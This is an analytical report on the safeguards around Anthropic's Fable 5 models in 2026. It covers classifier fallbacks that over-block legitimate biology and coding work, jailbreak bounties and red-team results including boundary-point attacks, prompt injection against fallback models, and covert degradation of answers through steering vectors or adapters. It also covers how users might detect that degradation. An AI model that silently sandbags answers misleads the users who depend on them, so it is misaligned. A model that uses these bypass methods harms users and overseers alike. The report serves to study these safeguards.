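The same calculation applies to two-stage screening. A probe that flagged 5% of harmless traffic would be intolerable by itself, but it would leave the slower second classifier only about 50,000 requests to check. If that classifier cleared four in five of the harmless ones, 9,999 harmless requests would remain blocked, as before. But a harmful request would get through if either stage missed it. To catch 99% overall, each stage would have to catch about 99.5%, assuming that their mistakes were unrelated. Anthropic's system is less rigid because the final decision uses both stages' results.

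Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure doesn't show whether the affected sessions had a few scattered false alarms or a run of them. It also doesn't show how much users differed. In June 2026, a virologist would have seen fallbacks almost constantly, while a novelist might never have seen one. Since the model itself almost never refused benign prompts in Anthropic's tests, the classifiers were probably responsible for most of the needless blocking. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters had drawn complaints about over-blocking before.

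The margin is also meant to absorb small failures. A user who gets slightly past the boundary can get answers only to requests that Anthropic blocked out of caution. Anthropic counted a disputed case from the first days after launch as one of these small failures. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models on June 12. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time.

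Anthropic tested the case on other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the demonstration. This supports Anthropic's view that the bypass had reached nothing unique to Fable 5, although the company had a strong incentive to conclude this while its product was off the market. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, so fixing a problem that Anthropic itself considered minor disrupted the work of programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

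### How the biology rule loosened

Anthropic set its widest safety margin in biology. Its earlier models had blocked a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries, so questions about blood tests went to Opus 4.8, as did questions about viruses.

The company no longer trusted the narrow rule, partly because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, they predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. They outperformed specialised protein models without any specific training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Medical research often overlaps with dangerous work in this way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure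 drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. From one step of that project, a classifier could detect only that someone was purifying a toxin.

Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had a more precise classifier, which it estimated would take weeks or months. It chose the broad block so that everyone else could use the model in the meantime. It then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data made from the revised rules. The update, announced on August 7, 2026, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work.

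If the mix of requests stayed the same, this figure also means that at least 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks under the June rule concerned questions that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later. It is less well documented how reliably the new classifier catches harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic checked that it would "still generally trigger" in those cases, which is less precise than a miss rate.

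Professional research benefited little. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A later help page, which also covers Fable 5.2, repeats this and describes the blocked share of dual-use biology as "a large fraction".

Cybersecurity followed in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic told users of Claude Code to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. It also described this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities, though still not to develop exploits for them. Blocking those searches was correct under the old policy, so allowing them doesn't reduce false positives. Block rates are hard to compare over time because a provider can lower them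 either by detecting harm more precisely or by narrowing what it counts as harmful.

### Where flagged requests go now

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and it again shares its underlying model with its Mythos counterpart. The basic design stayed the same, but fallback now applies to Anthropic's Opus models too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5* explains that these models have become capable enough to need restrictions. The table shows which model takes over when a classifier flags a request in the apps.

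| Flagged topic | From Fable 5.2 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Some work on developing frontier AI models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The replacement model depends on the subject. Anthropic considers Opus 5 safe enough to answer biology questions that Fable is not allowed to answer, because Opus 5 is weaker at the long research tasks that could lead to new discoveries. It trusts Opus 5 less in cybersecurity, so it sends blocked requests on that subject to the older Opus 4.8. As newer models improve, a provider using this approach has to keep an old model in service for each subject in which the next model up has become too capable, or block requests without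 a fallback.

The third row covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing the systems that train a model across many chips. Anthropic changed this restriction to a visible fallback two days after Fable 5 launched. The last row covers distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. At launch, distillation requests also fell back to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says Fable models can help with routine cybersecurity tasks but warns users to expect high fallback rates. It charges for some blocked requests, depending on the topic and whether the answer had begun.

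### Letting vetted users through

Classifiers cannot distinguish between users who send the same request for different reasons, whatever threshold is set, so providers have started to vet users. Trusted access programmes give vetted users a version of the system with fewer restrictions. Because Anthropic's restrictions are separate from the model's weights, it can lift them one subject at a time. In June 2026, it planned to let selected biologists use Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards still on.

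Anthropic now runs two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program first loosened the classifiers on Opus and Sonnet models for defensive security work. It now also covers Mythos, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version among the models security teams can apply to use. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. Anthropic built that programme with the US government and enrolled its first participants around the release of Mythos 5.1, which only a set of US organisations could use at first.

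Keeping track of who can use what is hard, even with Anthropic's own documentation. The product pages for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 list Opus 5.5 as part of the cybersecurity programme, while the help page on Opus 5.5 still lists it as excluded. The help page is probably out of date, but a security team that read only that page would not apply.

Vetting solves part of the problem that the classifier cannot, but it creates other problems. Small firms and independent researchers may find it harder than large companies to prove a legitimate purpose. The provider also gains influence over which firms can compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power in the security industry, where a firm's advantage used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure.

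### OpenAI's account-level design

OpenAI had tried a similar arrangement four months before Fable 5, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. This was its first launch with the safeguards that its internal risk framework requires at the "High" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

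The design combined refusal training for clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, with automated classifiers that checked for signs of suspicious activity. The system sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, indicates that the checks applied mostly to accounts at first. Anthropic's fallback, by contrast, depends on the content of a particular conversation. OpenAI users whose accounts were affected could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which involved verifying their identity. Companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed still more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only scheme.

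Checking accounts can reveal an attack that no single request would, and an attacker can't avoid detection by rewording one message. But a mistake affects the user more. In the invented example above, a wrongly flagged request means one weaker answer. If the same false alarm restricted the account, the user would also get the weaker model for later work, including work unrelated to security, until they proved who they were. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might occasionally flag legitimate users, or people not doing security work, and gave users a command for reporting mistakes. It expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic.

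Users could check the API's request logs to see which model had answered. The in-product notice at first appeared only in a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool, and OpenAI planned to add it to its other products within days. OpenAI also planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, saying that trusted access would not suit everyone.

Anthropic now considers what it calls "account trust signals" when refining the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which should help users with a long and ordinary history. OpenAI seems to have kept a separate model for security work in its current generation. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on a cybersecurity test, separately from GPT-6 Astra, the general model in the same column.

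## How well blocking holds up under attack

The safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5 are useful only if they hold up against people trying to get past them. Security researchers call this adversarial robustness. No developer expects to make a model impossible to jailbreak, so testers measure how much time, expertise and repetition someone needs to bypass the safeguards and get a dangerous task done, and how many other tasks the same bypass works for.

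A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to complete one blocked task, and the attacker has to start again for the next. A universal jailbreak unlocks most or all of the blocked tasks in a field at once. If a provider blocked a model from writing Lisp, a task-specific jailbreak might produce one function that reverses a list, while a universal one would get the model to write Lisp as it normally could. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which works only on requests that the company blocked as a precaution.

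At launch, Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and promised to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. The protection therefore depends partly on how soon the company learns of a jailbreak. If an attacker keeps one secret, Anthropic has to notice the misuse in its own traffic.

### The tests before launch

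A failed attack proves little about the blocking if the model couldn't have done the task anyway. Anthropic therefore chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, such as writing ransomware or exploiting a software flaw. When Fable 5 didn't complete one, the likely cause was a refusal or a block. But because older models can do these tasks, the results don't directly show how well the classifiers block the use of abilities that only the newest model has.

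Anthropic's own attacker was automated and built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. It could spend up to 400 turns on a task and go back to an earlier point whenever a classifier stopped it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both of which had their usual, lighter safeguards. Anthropic does not consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. It told SC Media that most of them did not represent real attacks and that it had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. Both points are reassuring, but the automated attacker's success rate is only a lower bound on what skilled people could achieve.

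Anthropic also invited outsiders to attack. Many of them worked on a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

| Attackers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
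| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack to the launch safeguards, and about five more on a published technique | One exploit of a Firefox flaw and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
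| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No help with harmful single questions |

Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI models, hosted both bounties. The figures for the public one imply about 36 seconds per attempt, so most attempts were presumably quick tries. Both successes involved simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. Participants had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, but a real attacker with an API account would not face this limit. Participants also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The target differed slightly from Fable 5 in that the probe read Opus 4.8's activations, though the classifier was the same.

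The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself, but identity checks and a short schedule kept the numbers down. A little arithmetic shows how much 2,000 failures can establish. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* were 0.15%, 2,000 attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time, so one cannot confidently rule out a success rate just below that from the bounty results. At 0.15%, someone who made 500 attempts would succeed slightly more often than not. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and a provider can close their accounts. Still, a perfect record over a few thousand attempts is little evidence of how well blocking would hold up against an attacker who can make many more.

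The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, produced the least favorable result. Within hours, its staff developed a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. The institute called these results interim and was still working on the attack when Fable 5 launched. It had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so it warned against using the hours it spent to compare Fable 5 with other models.

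The institute succeeded quickly on single questions, while the unnamed partner failed completely on them. The partner used jailbreaks that were already public, and Anthropic had trained its classifiers against known kinds of attack. A system can apparently resist every public jailbreak and still be broken within hours by specialists who build a new one. Tests with public jailbreaks are therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

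### The June 2026 suspension

Within days of Fable 5's release, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots as evidence of a jailbreak. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not show one, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development or a sophisticated cyberattack. This definition makes sense for judging danger, but it excludes some cases where a user gets the model to answer requests it should decline.

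The bypass that Amazon researchers reported had much larger consequences, leading to the export controls of June 12 and the suspension of both models. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #75*, notes that the order's ban on foreign nationals applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It also says the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

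The government cited national security. The Center for AI Safety explains that the concern was reasonable because Anthropic had decided the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get past them, the public would have the model that Anthropic had held back.

Anthropic replied that probably no developer can make a model perfectly robust, and that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. It also said it had found that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the code demonstrating an attack.

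Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, which might have produced more on harder targets. A government assessing a three-day-old model had reason to worry about that. But the order was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since the technique would have worked just as well for an American.

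Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement would be important evidence in Anthropic's favor, but outsiders cannot easily check this account. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

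Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique. Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. The block rate of over 99% does not measure how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported yet.

On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations that it trusted regain access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes these organisations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls.

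Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags. At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions had fallbacks, but as The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it only sets an upper limit on false alarms. It also predates the new classifier.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and governments had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early version of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

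| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it | It is already public |

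The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others, or if it has already exposed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. If the score for capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational, however broad, easy or well known it is.

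Anthropic treats a jailbreak as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or materially cuts the expertise, time or resources that an attacker needs, according to SecurityBrief UK. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very common piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let someone use a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would provide no capability gain, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak in that report would presumably also have scored at or near zero, although it led to the suspension of two models.

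Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to attackers' existing capabilities makes sense for a single finding. A jailbreak that gives attackers only what they already have doesn't help them, and treating it as an emergency takes staff away from worse problems. The principle works less well when several companies apply it at once. Suppose only two public models can find a certain kind of flaw, and attackers have jailbroken both. Each company could truthfully say that the other's model already offers the capability, so both jailbreaks would score zero, even though fixing both would take the capability away from attackers. Reviewers could avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model only with what other systems provide while their safeguards are working.

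The score can also be too low if reviewers consider only what a jailbreak has produced so far. Finding Log4Shell, a publicly known flaw, is worthless to an attacker today, but the same jailbreak might next find an unknown one. Before giving a jailbreak a score of zero, reviewers would need to try it on problems that weaker models cannot solve. Reviewers should also not work only for the provider, which has an interest in a low score.

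### Later models and the weak point in the fallback

Anthropic repeated and extended its tests for Fable 5.1, which it released on September 1, 2026. It found the new model about as robust as Fable 5 against an updated version of the automated attacker. Anthropic had added and removed tasks and improved the grading, so these results cannot be compared with the 5% from June.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that Fable 5.1 had only answered requests that its policy allows. In four cases the testers still got an exploit, each time because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable's help.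 If that prediction is wrong, Fable 5.1 contributed to a working attack even though every classifier operated as intended.

Other testers got less. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past Fable 5's classifiers and failed. It later ran more than 6,700 prompts against Fable 5.1 and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on only 2 of 200 questions, both dual-use.

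Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to use, on a model that gives attackers a great deal of help. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to develop might not qualify, so Anthropic's statement doesn't necessarily rule one out.

Anthropic's tests for prompt injection with the fallback switched on revealed a weakness in the fallback itself. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides an instruction in an email, web page or file, and an AI agent that reads it while working for the user may carry it out. If a classifier flags the task as related to cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 takes over, and the user's safety depends on how well that older model resists injected instructions. The table shows results for Fable 5.1 without the extra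 probes that Anthropic uses to detect them.

| Test | Share answered by a fallback model | Attacks that succeeded on the fallback | Attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark of collected attacks | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
| Automated attacker, coding tasks | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Stronger automated attacker, coding tasks | About 64% | Nearly 90% | 0 of 2,826 |

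The nearly 90% figure follows from the overall success rate of 56.87%, because all the successes came from the fallback. The extra probes cut that overall rate to 12.80% and the weaker attacker's rate from 9.26% to 2.05%.

The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, concludes that the system sends the riskiest-looking traffic to the least robust model. The coding results support this, but the test was harsh. Gray Swan trained its attackers on the same 40 scenarios that it used for scoring and allowed 200 attempts at each, which real attackers could rarely manage. The classifier also chose which requests fell back, so those requests may have been harder to resist, and the results don't show that Fable 5.1 would have withstood them. On the benchmark of collected attacks, the fallback made no difference.

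These attacks harmed the user whose agent followed a stranger's instruction, but they did not give anyone the cybersecurity abilities that the classifiers restrict. A provider could remove this risk by stopping a flagged task instead of passing it to a fallback model, but many harmless tasks would then stop as well. It could also use a more robust fallback model, if it has one that is weak enough at cybersecurity.

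Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again differ only in their safeguards, as Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). As the shared model improves, a successful jailbreak becomes more useful to an attacker, so classifiers offer less protection if they are only as hard to beat as last year's. Fable 5.2 still passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Unless Anthropic has strengthened the defences around that model, coding agents that fall back to it probably remain exposed to prompt injection.

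## Restrictions that users cannot see

When a classifier passes a Fable 5 request to an older model, the app tells the user. At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction that gave no notice. If Anthropic's system detected a request for help with developing frontier AI models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the answer. With hidden degradation like this, a user may use the weakened answer instead of rewording the request or going elsewhere, as they could after a refusal.

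### The June 2026 reversal

In its launch post of June 9, Anthropic listed three areas that its new classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to tell users about every fallback. Only the 319-page system card mentioned a fourth area, which covered work such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up training across many machines and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model for these requests and that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage the day after the launch post in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

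Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included open-source researchers, former Anthropic employees and safety experts who usually side with the company. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the launch post's omission of the fourth area "quite misleading".

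Anthropic backed down within two days. It said it had made the wrong trade-off, apologised, and began sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notifying users, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology. On June 11 it revised the system card to reflect the change. The export controls took Fable 5 off the market a day later for unrelated reasons, so the hidden restriction was in place for about three days at most.

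### How to weaken an answer without notice

The original card named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples of methods. Anthropic did not explain which it used for which requests, and the revised card no longer names them. All three can leave the model's ordinary weights intact, so a provider can weaken some answers and not others. For example, a provider that doesn't want its model to write Lisp could weaken its Lisp answers instead of blocking them.

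Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. The system might add an instruction to use only beginners' methods, or remove details that the model needs. If a user asks for a function that reverses a list, the model might then write one that works on short lists but crashes on long ones. The user sees the original message and the reply, but not the edited prompt.

A steering vector changes the activations. To make one, a developer can run the model on examples of clumsy Lisp and of skilled Lisp, average the activations for each set, and subtract the second average from the first. While the model answers a flagged request, the system adds the resulting vector *v* to the activations *a* at one or more layers:

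a′ = a + α · v

The number α sets the strength of the push. A value of zero has no effect, and a very large value can make the output incoherent. A moderate value causes errors that the model sometimes makes without the push.

These errors are hard to recognise as deliberate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a Lisp program has five points at which the model has to choose between the right function and a plausible wrong one, and that it normally chooses correctly 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Models turn token scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so steering that lowers the right function's score by 2 relative to the wrong one's divides the odds by e², or about 7.4. The model now chooses correctly about 55% of the time, and the chance that all five choices are right falls from 59% to 5%. But the unsteered model also makes each of these mistakes one time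 in ten, so nobody could tell from a single faulty program whether the provider had steered the model.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of added or selected weights and leaves the rest alone. A common version, low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's large weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* is an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, it contains about 67 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.2% as many. The provider could train *B* and *A* on mediocre Lisp and switch them on only for flagged requests. The model can reveal an added instruction by repeating its prompt to the user, but an adapter like this adds nothing to the prompt.

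Weakening a model on one subject without affecting others proved difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5. It compared the behaviour to "answer thrashing", its term for a model's struggle to settle on an answer, which it had documented in Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress in the model's output and, with probes, in its activations. By those measures, the model showed no more distress with the launched version than without the safeguard.

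Anthropic also described the plan to Claude models and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos* (2026), doubts the finding about distress and thinks the model's objections should have deterred the company. These measurements cannot establish whether the model experiences anything, and Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic not to take its self-reports at face value.

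The safeguard was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own rules for the model. Under Claude's Constitution, which is separate from the rules for the classifiers, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, and should avoid "deceptively sandbagging". Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes hidden degradation as plausibly contrary to that commitment. Even if Claude had followed the rule perfectly, the user would still have received a sandbagged answer, because the system around the model degraded it.

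### What secrecy gains

In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic defended its original choice to hide the safeguard as a way to launch quickly with few false alarms. It argued that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests.

The first part of this argument has good technical support. A notice gives an attacker a clear yes or no after every attempt, which an automated attack can use to improve the next attempt. The LessWrong post cites boundary-point jailbreaking, an attack of this kind that the UK AI Security Institute used to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answers whether a change of wording worked.

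Larger drops in quality are easier to detect. In the Lisp example, steering cut the share of correct programs from 59% to 5%. An attacker who knew both rates could request six programs and tell whether steering was on, with less than a 5% chance of error either way. If steering had cut the share only to 50%, the attacker would need about 330 programs for the same confidence. A provider can therefore hide slight degradation more easily, but slight degradation also withholds less of the capability.

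A hidden restriction probably works better for frontier AI development than it would for Lisp, because testing a Lisp function takes seconds, while finding out whether advice on a large training run was poor could take weeks of computing. Attackers may also not know how well the unrestricted model would have done. One commenter on the LessWrong post expected Chinese developers to learn to recognise degraded answers within hours, but another doubted that anyone who had never seen Fable's full ability could do it so easily.

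Anthropic also warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests. One of the commenters had already had a probable false alarm, when Fable switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter would have missed the switch without the notice, despite having relevant expertise.

Hiding a restriction makes its false alarms harder to correct. Users cannot report a mistake that they don't know about, so the provider loses complaints that would help it improve its classifier. The provider could also widen the restriction, and outsiders could not tell this apart from a general decline in the model. Many people on social media insisted that the hidden safeguard affected far more than 0.03% of traffic. They offered little evidence, but the safeguard's design made such evidence very hard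 to gather.

Anthropic's point about speed looks weaker in hindsight because the company already had visible fallbacks for three other subjects, including a very imprecise one for biology. It could have accepted the same imprecision for AI development, and did so within days. Another question in the LessWrong post is why Anthropic did not use hidden degradation against hacking and weapons development, where a failure would seem to matter more, if it resists jailbreaks better. One good reason is that defenders make the same requests as attackers. A security team that asked for the flaws in its own software and got a deliberately poor search might conclude that the software was safe.

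### Restricting rivals' AI research

Making the safeguard visible did not settle whether Anthropic should restrict AI research at all. The company worried that Claude could speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but may lack comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but such terms mainly deter people who intend to follow them. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic later named foreign adversaries as the main target, and they have little reason to fear a lawsuit or a closed account.

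Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. In a thread that Willison (2026) reposted, Howard proposed instead that the company with the top model should not use it to develop frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but a rival could use the top model to build a better one. Howard is right, though, that restricting only outsiders widens the leader's advantage. Howard does not want AI development to slow down, and offered the proposal as a test of whether Anthropic meant what it said.

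Anthropic had an answer to that test. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic wrote shortly before the launch that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but that Anthropic would not pause alone because the least cautious developers could catch up. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic is more careful than the companies it wants to hold back, and people who doubt that it is will see the restriction as a way to protect a lead.

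Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the hidden restriction "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted the visible restrictions on cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but consistent. Lambert thought the hidden one looked like "market entrenchment", since Anthropic had not treated the subject as it treated its other safety concerns. Lambert also considers it important for safety that people outside a few large companies understand how to build these models, and those people were among the most likely to trigger the safeguard.

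The restriction withholds something valuable. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming test drawn from real open-source projects, Fable 5 scored 29.3%, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A researcher who gets only Opus 4.8 is at a disadvantage to one inside Anthropic, though still better off on this test than one using GPT-5.5.

It is less clear how much the restriction reduces risk. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its own rate of progress. These findings do not contradict the case for the safeguard, since a model could fall well short of both thresholds and still help a rival, but they make it less urgent. The card also lists undermining research at other AI developers among the ways a misaligned Claude might cause harm. Mowshowitz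 sees a tension between that worry and the new limits, and the hidden version came uncomfortably close to Anthropic deliberately undermining rivals' research itself.

The restriction's scope matters as much as its purpose. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restriction would weaken AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The written policy was much narrower than his complaint suggests. But frontier development is hard to distinguish from other research on language models, and a classifier will sometimes make mistakes. The LessWrong post mentions friends in AI safety research who hesitated to use Fable at all because they could not tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard.

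The reversal satisfied the critics to different degrees. Lambert welcomed it but said that it did not fully restore trust. Willison would prefer Anthropic to drop the whole category (*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, 2026). Mowshowitz defends the visible version because any company may reasonably refuse to let customers use its product to build a competitor. That is a fair commercial position, but it doesn't need a safety argument. Safety and competition both favour the restriction, so its existence is poor evidence of which motive is stronger. It would be better evidence if Anthropic gave independent safety researchers access or limited its own use, since a company interested only in its lead would have little reason to do either.

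### What a user can infer from a bad answer

Blocking, rerouting and degrading a request can all stop the user from getting what the best model could have produced, but they differ in what the user can conclude afterwards.

| | What the user sees | What a bad answer could mean | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible refusal | A notice or an apology | No answer to misjudge, though the refusal may be a mistake | Reword, appeal or use another tool |
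| Labelled fallback | An answer and the name of the weaker model | The weaker model fell short, and the stronger one might not have | Judge the answer by the weaker model's usual standard |
| Unlabelled fallback | An answer that seems to come from the stronger model | The stronger model fell short, or a weaker one answered | Compare it with the weaker model's answers, if they suspect a switch |
| Hidden degradation | An answer that seems to come from the stronger model | The model fell short, or the provider weakened it by an unknown amount | Check everything independently |

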